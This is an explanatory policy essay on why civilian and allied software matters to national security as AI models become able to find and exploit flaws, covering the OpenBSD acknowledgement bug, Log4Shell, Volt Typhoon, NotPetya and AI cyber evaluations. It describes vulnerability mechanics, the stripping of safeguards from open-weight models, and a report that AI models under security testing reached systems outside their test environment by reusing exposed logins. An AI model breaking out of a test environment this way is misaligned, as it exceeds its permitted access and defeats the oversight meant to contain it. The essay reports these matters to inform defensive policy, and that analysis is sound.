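# The national security case for protecting domestic and allied software against AI-enabled hacking

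## Software flaws, AI that finds them, and the argument in outline

Almost everything a modern country relies on runs on software, and almost all software contains mistakes. Some of these mistakes let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. For decades only a few specialists could find the serious ones, which protected many systems whose owners had done little to secure them. In 2026 AI companies began to offer models that can find serious flaws at or near the specialists' level.

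Governments increasingly treat software flaws as a strategic danger, even outside military systems. A hostile state with a strong enough AI model might find and exploit flaws in the code that runs hospitals, banks and water utilities faster than the owners can repair them. The national security case for protecting domestic and allied software starts from this worry. Its proponents conclude that governments should prioritise cyber defence and have a say in who may use the strongest models and when.

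### One flaw and its repair

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. One of the best-documented flaws sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, a free operating system that many organisations use for firewalls. OpenBSD has a reputation for being unusually hard to break into. Researchers at the American AI company Anthropic found the flaw with an AI model in early 2026, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how the flaw works in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

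The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol computers use to send each other numbered packets of data over the internet. The receiving machine acknowledges what has arrived, so that the sender knows what to send again. In 1998 OpenBSD's developers added an option called selective acknowledgement, which lets a receiver report gaps. For example, it can report that bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived but 11 to 14 are missing. The sending machine keeps a list of these gaps. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the machine shrinks or deletes the gaps it covers. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap beyond the last one, the machine adds it to the end of the list.

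The code contained two mistakes, each harmless without the other. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start, and it assumed that the list would still have an entry to which a new gap could attach. That assumption fails only if a single acknowledgement deletes the one remaining gap and also calls for a new one. For this to happen, the start of the range must be both at or below the old gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is impossible with ordinary numbers. But TCP's numbers are 32 bits long and return to zero after reaching their maximum, and OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. If an attacker places the start about 2^31 (a little over two billion) away from where it belongs, the subtraction overflows and both comparisons come out true. The machine then tries to write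 to an invalid address and crashes.

An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. In this case, the exploit is little more than an ordinary connection and a malformed acknowledgement, which an attacker could send repeatedly to keep a machine down.

Until Anthropic reported it, the flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have repaired. Someone who finds a zero-day and means harm writes an exploit and uses or sells it, while a well-meaning finder tells the maker privately and keeps quiet until the repair is out. Carlini and colleagues placed a then unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a sealed-off computing environment with the source code and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at weak points, ran the software to test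 its guesses and wrote up what it found. The team did this about a thousand times, pointing different copies of the model at different files. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the acknowledgement flaw cost under $50, but the team concedes that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

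A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. In the small patch that OpenBSD (2026) distributes for this flaw, two added lines discard any acknowledgement whose range starts too early, and one altered line makes the system check that the list still has an entry before attaching anything. The developers made the change on 19 March. The next day one of them, bluhm (2026), told users of versions 7.7 and 7.8 in *OpenBSD Errata* that the fix was out and that most could install it with the system's update tool.

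A patch protects only those who install it. It also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the developers changed. An attack on systems that have not yet installed an existing patch is a *known-flaw attack* (specialists say "n-day"), and Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to such attacks. OpenBSD's users had about two weeks to update before Anthropic made its discovery public on 7 April.

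Headlines overstated the seriousness of this flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine but not read or control it. OpenBSD's developers filed the patch as a "reliability fix", and the technology journalist Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks it likely that nobody ever used the flaw in practice. In the same research, Mythos Preview found a more serious, 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. It gives anyone on the internet complete control of machines that run a common file-sharing service, and Mythos Preview found it and wrote the working exploit with no human help after the first prompt. The OpenBSD case is still the more instructive about cost, because a search at the price of a used car found what careful people had missed in 27 years of reading the code.

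### The models and the people who might use them

A *cyber-capable model* is an AI model that can find or exploit vulnerabilities at or near the level of skilled specialists. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes such models similarly and adds that they can carry out complex operations with minimal human input. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the narrower term *covered frontier model* for a model whose cyber skills pass a classified threshold.

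Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool, but Carlini and colleagues write that its model's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. They write that the same improvements make the model better at patching. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will also have built one that can hack, and nobody can build a model for defenders without building most of what attackers need.

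A developer can surround the model with *safeguards*, which are training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply. A *trusted partner* is an organisation that a developer or a government has cleared for early or less restricted use. Safeguards sometimes fail, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to users who try to trick it.

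Such controls also depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an *open-weight model*, so its developer cannot withdraw it, and a determined user can remove its safeguards. For this reason, Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an outside analysis of the April announcement, treats safeguards as a workable strategy only if every model with the dangerous skills has them, including Chinese open models.

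In US and allied documents, "adversaries" usually means the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the hackers who work for them. Officials do not normally use the word for criminal gangs, though gangs raise many of the same problems. "Allies" is a looser term for countries that have defence treaties or close intelligence ties with the United States, including Britain, most of the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia. Decisions about AI access have not always distinguished allies from other countries. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the export order of June 2026 shut out every foreign national, so it treated a British bank's security staff the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Software patches also protect users in allied and adversary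 countries alike, since anyone who installs the OpenBSD patch gets the protection.

### The main events of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and, under Project Glasswing, lets about 50 organisations use it for defence.
- 2 June: President Trump signs the executive order, which provides for voluntary government access to the strongest models before release. The same day, in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company adds about 150 organisations.
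- 9 June: Anthropic puts a model of this class on general sale for the first time, as Claude Fable 5, and gives trusted partners Mythos 5.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic, unable to check nationality in real time, switches them off for everyone.
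- 30 June: The department lifts the order, DW reported. Access to Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its strongest models on sale in December 2026.

### The argument in five steps

Officials and companies rarely set the case out in full. Reconstructed as a chain, it runs as follows.

1. Civilian and allied software is part of what a state must defend.
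2. AI makes finding and exploiting flaws much cheaper.
3. Adversaries will have such AI soon, but not at once.
4. Defenders can use the interval to remove more danger than they create.
5. Deciding who may use the strongest models preserves that interval or makes use of it.

Therefore governments should give this defence priority and take part in decisions on access.

Anthropic made nearly the whole argument in its Glasswing announcement. It listed banking, medical records and power grids among the things at stake, said that the cost and expertise needed for an attack had dropped dramatically, and warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It wrote that these capabilities, if unchecked, could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies". It presented Glasswing as "an urgent attempt to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes".

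Anthropic also sells the models concerned. It covered the first months of Glasswing with up to $100 million in usage credits, and set later prices for Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and $125 per million output tokens. It therefore gains from a reputation for having built something too powerful to release, and when it argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, it is also arguing for its own lead. But a company that holds a model back loses sales, so its commercial incentives are mixed. Outsiders could check little at the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and by Anthropic's own count more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and therefore secret. For some of them, the company published cryptographic hashes, short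 fingerprints of the withheld reports, so that readers can later confirm that the reports existed in April. The OpenBSD flaw is better established because the project's own developers accepted it and fixed it.

The steps in the argument need different kinds of support. Deciding whether civilian software is part of national defence depends partly on a judgement about what a state owes its citizens, but people can measure whether AI has made attacks cheaper. The thousand runs on OpenBSD are one small measurement of this.

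Step 3 is a forecast that could be wrong in two ways. If adversaries are many years from having such AI, there is no hurry, and if they already have it, defenders have no interval to use. The *capability lag* is the time between one group of models reaching a level of skill and another group matching it. The *head start* is the period in which defenders can use a capability that adversaries do not yet have. It is shorter than the lag by however long defenders wait for access. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, and concludes that restricting release "only buys time".

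Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on step 4, which requires more than finding flaws. Someone must check each report, write the patch and persuade owners to install it, while attackers can learn from every published patch where to look. The model may also leak. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, citing the precedent of fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they also became a standard part of defence. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may gain the advantage in the short run if developers release models carelessly.

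Step 5 covers two policies that are easy to confuse. A government or company can try to keep the strongest models from adversaries for longer. Or it can give defenders earlier or fuller use of them than others get, which is known as *differential access*.

Someone can accept everything up to this point and still reject step 5. Limits on access may shut out more defenders than attackers, since a small software firm or a town's water utility is unlikely to be on a list of trusted partners. The limits may also fail to keep the capability from attackers. Anthropic examined the flaws behind the June export order and found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Someone persuaded by either point could want the government to spend heavily on patching and help hospitals and utilities use tools already on general sale, but not restrict the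 release of models.

The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, also treats the two matters separately. In one section, the president told agencies to prioritise defending federal systems and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. In another, he made early government access to new models voluntary and specified that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department nevertheless restricted two models under export controls.

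Step 5 does not depend on step 4 either. Someone who expects defenders to waste the interval may want tighter limits on access, because delay would then be about the only protection left. A person can also accept that access decisions matter without endorsing any particular decision or who makes it. Anthropic took that position in June, when it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set down in statute, and that the export order was not such a process.

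## Why civilian and allied software counts as a national security matter

Step 1 of the argument is that a state must defend civilian and allied software as well as its own. A sceptic can fairly ask why, since banks guard themselves against burglars without the army's help, and shoplifting is not considered a threat to national security.

Proponents make three separate arguments for treating civilian and allied software as a national security matter, though speeches often mix them together. First, civilian and military systems run much of the same code, so a state cannot secure one and neglect the other. Second, hostile states have already broken into civilian networks and seem to be keeping that access for use in a crisis. Third, firms spend too little on secure software because much of the loss from a failure falls on other people.

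### The same code everywhere

Programmers usually build on libraries, ready-made pieces of code that do common jobs. Log4j is a free library that keeps a log of what a program does. Volunteers maintain it, and developers have put it into thousands of other software packages, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). President Biden had set up the board to study major cyber incidents, and the Log4j event was its first case.

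In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look things up while writing a log entry. If an entry contained a reference in a certain format, Log4j fetched whatever was at the address in the reference. Programs log a lot of text that strangers supply, such as the name typed into a login form, so an attacker could enter a reference to his own server, and Log4j would fetch code from it and run it. This flaw became known as Log4Shell. US government analysts gave it the top severity score of 10 because an attacker needed no account, no great skill and no mistake by a user.

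An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. On 9 December, while the volunteers were still preparing the fix, a Chinese security firm posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working exploit. The volunteers rushed out the patch the next day. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Defenders had hundreds of millions of devices to check and no list of where Log4j was used. Researchers then found more flaws in the library, so anyone who patched on 10 December had to install three more updates by the end of the month. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, roughly sixteen years of work for one person.

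Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the Log4j flaw let attackers take over industrial control systems, web servers and consumer electronics. Armed forces use Windows laptops, commercial routers and Java programs like everyone else, and they had no separate military edition of Log4j. Anthropic made a similar point when it expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026. Many of the new partners maintain code that governments rely on, and the company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it reached that figure.

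Log4Shell is better evidence of exposure than of harm. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, and it was somewhat surprised that exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted. The board could not tell whether the rush to patch had worked or the experts had overestimated the danger, because many organisations do not record such attacks and nobody keeps an authoritative count. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also worried that the Chinese government might learn of serious flaws before a patch exists, because Chinese law requires companies to report them to the state.

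### Access placed in advance

Volt Typhoon is the Western name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates the group's first known intrusions to mid-2021. The group broke into organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases. Its targets included utilities, ports and shipping, transport, communications and government.

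In May 2023, Microsoft published its findings alongside an advisory from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

*Pre-positioning* means breaking into a network to have access on a particular day, rather than to copy data. That day might be the start of a war over Taiwan, when breaking in from scratch could take too long. Until then the intruder does as little as possible, so observers have to infer the purpose from the intruder's behaviour and choice of targets. Nobody has published a Chinese order that confirms it. China denies the charge, and its national computer virus centre argued in 2024 that US agencies had invented the story.

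The official American view has been fairly steady. The 2025 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies named Volt Typhoon and described a campaign to prepare "attacks during crisis or conflict", as the news site MeriTalk reported. The next edition, published by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) in March, leaves out the name, which BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticises. The omission probably does not mean that the agencies had changed their minds. The 2026 edition still calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US government, private and infrastructure networks, and says that both China and Russia are continuing to pre-position. In April, British and allied agencies again named Volt Typhoon, in an advisory posted by IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints. The advisory says the group used networks of hijacked devices to "pre-position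 offensive cyber capabilities" on critical national infrastructure.

Newer research suggests that Volt Typhoon has adapted well to being caught. The FBI disrupted one of the group's networks of hijacked devices in early 2024. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group then relied more on a method that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. The hackers route each operation through a short-lived chain of other people's routers and office equipment, which they can rebuild from different devices in under two minutes. Sessions last about four hours on average, and the hackers clean up afterwards.

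Lumen's researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, telecoms providers and organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and the emergency services. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said Energy Department facilities were also affected.

Ordinary software flaws make much of this possible. Kapko reports that the group has exploited or abused more than 27 classes of device and used zero-days in several products, including Versa Director. Service providers use Versa Director to manage their customers' networks, so one flaw in it can give attackers access to many networks at once.

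Of the three claims, pre-placed access is the strongest reason to treat civilian software as a national security matter, because it involves a hostile state with a plausible purpose. The damage is still hypothetical, though, because no public record shows Volt Typhoon using its access to shut down any system.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a flaw in a firm's product carries a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost the firm $5 million and everyone else $500 million. Removing the flaw is worth $50,000 a year to the firm and about $5 million a year to society. A firm that considers only its own losses will spend no more than about $50,000 a year to remove it. Economists call the difference an externality, and the usual example is factory smoke.

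NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack of its decade, began with a small firm of this kind, the maker of an accounting program called M.E.Doc that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Attackers broke into the program's update system and on 27 June 2017 used it to plant malicious code on customers' computers. The code scrambled their disks and demanded $300, but the attackers had built no working way to restore the data, so the attack was sabotage disguised as extortion. The European repository that published Bamber and Shelley attributes it to Sandworm, a Russian group, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

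The code spread by itself through office networks, and it reached companies' networks in other countries through their branches in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and put its loss at $200 million to $300 million. A hospital system in Pennsylvania, a Dutch delivery company that belongs to FedEx and an American drug maker together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the US indictment. The maker of M.E.Doc could not have paid even a small share of these losses. The head of Ukraine's cyber police said at the time that antivirus companies had repeatedly warned the software maker about its security.

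Some of the damage does not fit the theory, however. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, three months before the attack. Firms that had not installed the patch bore the resulting losses themselves, so they had enough reason to install it but misjudged the risk.

Log4j is a clearer example of the problem. The volunteers who maintained it earned nothing from the thousands of products that contained their work, and each product's maker could leave the checking to someone else. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the volunteers who write open-source software lack the resources to have experts audit their code, and it recommended more public and private funding for such audits. It also recommended a study of the incentives for building secure software, which suggests that in 2022 researchers had theorized about these incentives far more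 than they had measured them.

Underinvestment in software security would alone justify the kinds of rules, liability or subsidies that governments use to address pollution. It becomes a national security matter only where a hostile state would want to control the unprotected systems.

### Why allied software belongs in the argument

The attackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also hit companies in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States, because they too ran Windows on connected networks. A country that secures only the computers on its own soil is still exposed to attacks that spread from its companies' foreign trading partners.

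Suppliers also serve customers abroad. The organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June are based in more than 15 countries, and most provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. If a supplier in one of these countries ships a flawed update, its foreign customers install it too.

American forces abroad also depend on civilian companies. Those in Japan or Germany get power, water and telephone service from local companies, and in a war much of their equipment would travel on commercial ships and through foreign ports. Maersk, for example, has an American subsidiary that carries cargo for the US government. An attacker who wanted to slow a deployment might find it easier to break into a port operator's networks than a navy's.

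Allies also share what they find. Security agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain co-signed the FBI's October advisory, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre prepared the April advisory on hijacked devices with 15 partners from nine other countries, according to NCSC-NZ's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026). This sharing helps every ally, but it also lets a spy look for one ally's secrets on the worst-defended network that holds a copy.

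Most of the allied software that matters to Britain or Japan is American. The national security argument gives the US government a reason to care about the security of a Danish shipping line, and it gives the British government at least as strong a reason to care how well American companies secure their products. The argument is weaker for an ally with few shared suppliers and no shared bases. It also does not establish that allies should get the strongest AI models, which is a separate decision.

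### Where crime ends and national security begins

A usable test for whether a hack is a national security matter is whether a hostile state controls the outcome, or whether the damage is too widespread for the owner, the police and the ordinary emergency services to handle. A foreign culprit or severe harm to a single victim is not enough, because the term would mean very little if it covered every hack.

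When a gang locks one hospital's files for ransom, patients may die. This is a serious crime but not a national security matter, because the gang wants money and neighbouring hospitals can take the ambulances. It would become a national security matter if the same flaw let the gang lock the files of every hospital in a region, leaving the ambulances with nowhere to go.

A state's involvement can also make a hack a national security matter. On 11 March 2026, hackers linked to Iran claimed an attack on an American medical technology company, in retaliation for US strikes on Iran. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that they claimed to have erased 200,000 systems. North Korea commits ordinary crimes as state policy, which makes it harder to separate crime from national security threats. Its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year, and its hackers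 are expanding into ransomware.

A dormant implant in a power company is nearly the opposite case, because it has not yet caused an outage or any other loss. Yet if a hostile state controls the implant, this is the clearest security matter of the three, since that state can choose when to use it. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) cites court records that describe a China-backed campaign that ran for years and reached power companies and the Department of Energy. If a gang controlled the same implant, the case would start as a crime and become a security matter when the gang sold the implant to a government, and the power company would probably never hear about the sale.

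The theft of customer records becomes a national security matter when the records help a foreign intelligence service find, follow or blackmail people the state depends on. Most such thefts are ordinary crimes, even when they involve millions of names and card numbers. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. A telephone company's records can be nearly as useful to a foreign service, because they show whom an official calls.

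In their 2026 assessment, the intelligence agencies list ransomware groups alongside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as critical threats to US networks. That is defensible for ransomware as a whole, which disrupts infrastructure on a large scale, but not every ransomware attack on a hospital is an act of foreign policy.

### Objections

Many intruders get in without exploiting a software flaw, so even perfect code would not stop them. They guess or steal a password, or trick an employee into letting them in. North Korea places its own technicians in Western companies under false identities, and the U.S. Intelligence Community warns that such insiders endanger even well-defended targets. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the current attention to the most advanced AI may leave basic measures undone, such as proper authentication and resistance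 to phishing.

Serious attackers, however, mostly combine software flaws with stolen or guessed passwords. NotPetya used a Windows flaw to get into unpatched machines, then took passwords from their memory and used them to log in to patched ones. The hackers described in the FBI's October 2026 advisory try common passwords across many accounts and also exploit old flaws. Closing either route would have protected some of the victims in both cases.

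But the same advisory supports part of the objection. The eight flaws it lists have catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023, so these victims needed to install old patches and turn on two-step login far more than they needed anyone to find new flaws. Step 1 therefore holds only as a claim about protecting systems, not about perfecting code.

Others accept the danger but argue that intruders will get in, so the money should go towards learning to keep the country working while they are inside. The US government has moved some way towards this view. The acting head of CISA, its civilian cyber defence agency, calls major disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

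In May 2026 the agency launched CI Fortify, a programme that asks infrastructure operators to prepare for isolation and recovery. Isolation means running a plant while it is cut off from the internet, suppliers and other outside networks. Recovery means restoring damaged systems while still cut off, by hand if necessary (TechInformed). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) attributes the programme to growing evidence that adversaries are already inside operators' networks, and notes that it is not binding. The American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed it as "excellent and timely guidance".

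It is unknown whether a dollar spent on resilience buys more security than a dollar spent on patching, and the answer surely varies by system. A water company can open valves by hand, but a bank cannot keep millions of accounts on paper, and rehearsing for an attack does not make a stolen secret confidential again. The costs also scale differently, because every plant must practise isolating its own systems, while one patch to a shared library can protect everyone who installs it. The two approaches mostly complement each other, since a plant with fewer intruders in its network has less to recover from.

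Deterrence is harder to judge. Fear of retaliation may be why Volt Typhoon has not used its access, and if so, deterrence has been well worth the effort. But it works badly against gangs, and against hackers who, like Volt Typhoon, work hard to hide their tracks. It would also fail to stop the use of access placed for the first day of a war, because a state that has decided on war has already accepted the risk of retaliation.

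The last objection is more political than technical. *Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional powers and fewer decision-makers. RUSI sees this happening in AI policy, where a few officials and companies increasingly decide who may use the strongest models, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. Software is easy to securitise because it is in almost everything.

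*Senator Coons statement on Anthropic’s launch of Project Glasswing* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) shows how closely civilian cybersecurity is tied to national security. Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending in the Senate, moves from attacks on hospitals and banks in one sentence to the military advantage of winning an AI race in the next.

The reply is that step 1 concerns what a state should protect and leaves open who decides and how. Coons himself goes on to ask Congress for clear rules, which is ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that advanced AI deserves some security attention, and it contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out officials' powers to examine models. The intelligence agencies open their 2026 assessment by warning against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States.

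Citizens can hold a government to that standard by asking it to name the adversary, the service at risk and the date on which any special powers end. For Volt Typhoon, a government can name the adversary and the service. It cannot honestly give an end date, because the hackers rebuild their network every day and copies of Log4j from 2021 may still be running in the 2030s. The threat therefore calls for permanent laws that a legislature has debated, rather than emergency powers, which suit temporary dangers.

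## How AI changes the finding and exploiting of flaws

Step 2 of the argument is that AI makes it much cheaper to find and exploit flaws. The thousand runs on OpenBSD are good evidence about finding flaws. But someone who wants to black out a city must also turn a flaw into a working exploit, and then get from the first machine they reach to the machines that control the power. These are three different skills, in people as well as in models, and researchers test for them in different ways.

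### How a model searches for flaws

Fuzzers, the older automated tools, feed a program random inputs to make it crash. They are fast and cheap to run because they don't analyze how the program works. But they rarely find a flaw that depends on one very unusual condition, and they cannot detect a flaw that causes no crash, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

A model reads code more like a human reviewer. It looks for places where the program might not behave as the programmer intended, then tests its guesses, as it did with OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues first had Mythos Preview rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Copies of the model then examined the files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final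 copy reread the reports and discarded those that were correct but unimportant.

One result was a flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service uses. When decoding a common video format, FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice, or part of the picture, each small block belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never get near it. But someone could build a video with so many slices that one of them gets the reserved number. FFmpeg then treats an empty space as part of a real slice, writes outside its own memory and crashes.

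The underlying mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic reports that automated tools had run the affected line five million times without catching the problem. The error appears only with an extremely large number of slices, which a random file almost never has, but a reader of the code can notice that the reserved number is also a possible slice number. The researchers did not consider this vulnerability critical and expected it to be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up several other important flaws.

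Models also report flaws that don't exist, so finding flaws at low cost depends on being able to check the reports at low cost. For memory errors, a tool called a sanitizer checks these reports almost perfectly by watching the program run and flagging any access to memory that is off limits. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg, and the 112 flaws from an earlier model that they reported to Firefox's developers were all real. No tool can do the same for the faulty login page, because only someone who knows whom the page should admit can tell that the result is wrong. The team says that Mythos Preview reliably finds flaws of this kind too, but concedes that it cannot validate them nearly as well.

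### Turning a flaw into an exploit

A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one small forbidden thing, such as reading or overwriting a small piece of memory. Layered defences in operating systems and browsers make this nearly useless on its own. Linux, for example, loads its core at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite something does not know what he is overwriting. He needs another flaw that reveals the layout, and sometimes a third or fourth. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to combine such flaws into complete attacks concerned Anthropic most, and was one of its main reasons for holding back a general release.

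The ability to exploit flaws appeared suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave it flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from websites, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same test. Another test ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

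The results on Linux were more mixed. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux's core that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them because of the layered defences. It did build nearly a dozen exploits, each combining two to four flaws, that give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers, but failed to turn it into a working exploit.

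Skill at exploiting known flaws may matter more in practice. The team gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, filed in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each without help, and succeeded more than half the time. Professional testers told the team that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. This speed matters because, once a patch is out, people who have not yet installed it are protected only by the time an attacker needs to write an exploit. If an owner installs patches every two weeks, an attacker who needs three weeks per exploit will usually be too late, but one who needs an afternoon could have days to use it.

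### Moving through a network

Anthropic ran all of these tests itself. The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. It builds simulated company networks and has a model attack them from the inside. The attacker has to find the machines on the network, gain further privileges, and keep track of a plan for many hours.

The best known of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did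 not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck among the ordinary computers there. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI acknowledged that these networks were easy targets. Nobody was watching for intruders, and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

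AISI has since built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

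The result has limits. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra an initial advantage and that, again, no security team was watching. The result is still an improvement on April, when the best model finished an easier network, with a planted route, in fewer than a third of its attempts.

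In a newer test, the American consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack industrial equipment of the kind that runs factories and utilities, in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, moved physical machinery, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about such attacks.

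Real networks are sometimes no harder to break into than simulated ones. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while undergoing security tests, AI models from four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) reached systems outside the test environment. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

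### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also tries to measure how fast models are improving. It has a set of short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and it estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It then uses a model's results to calculate the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

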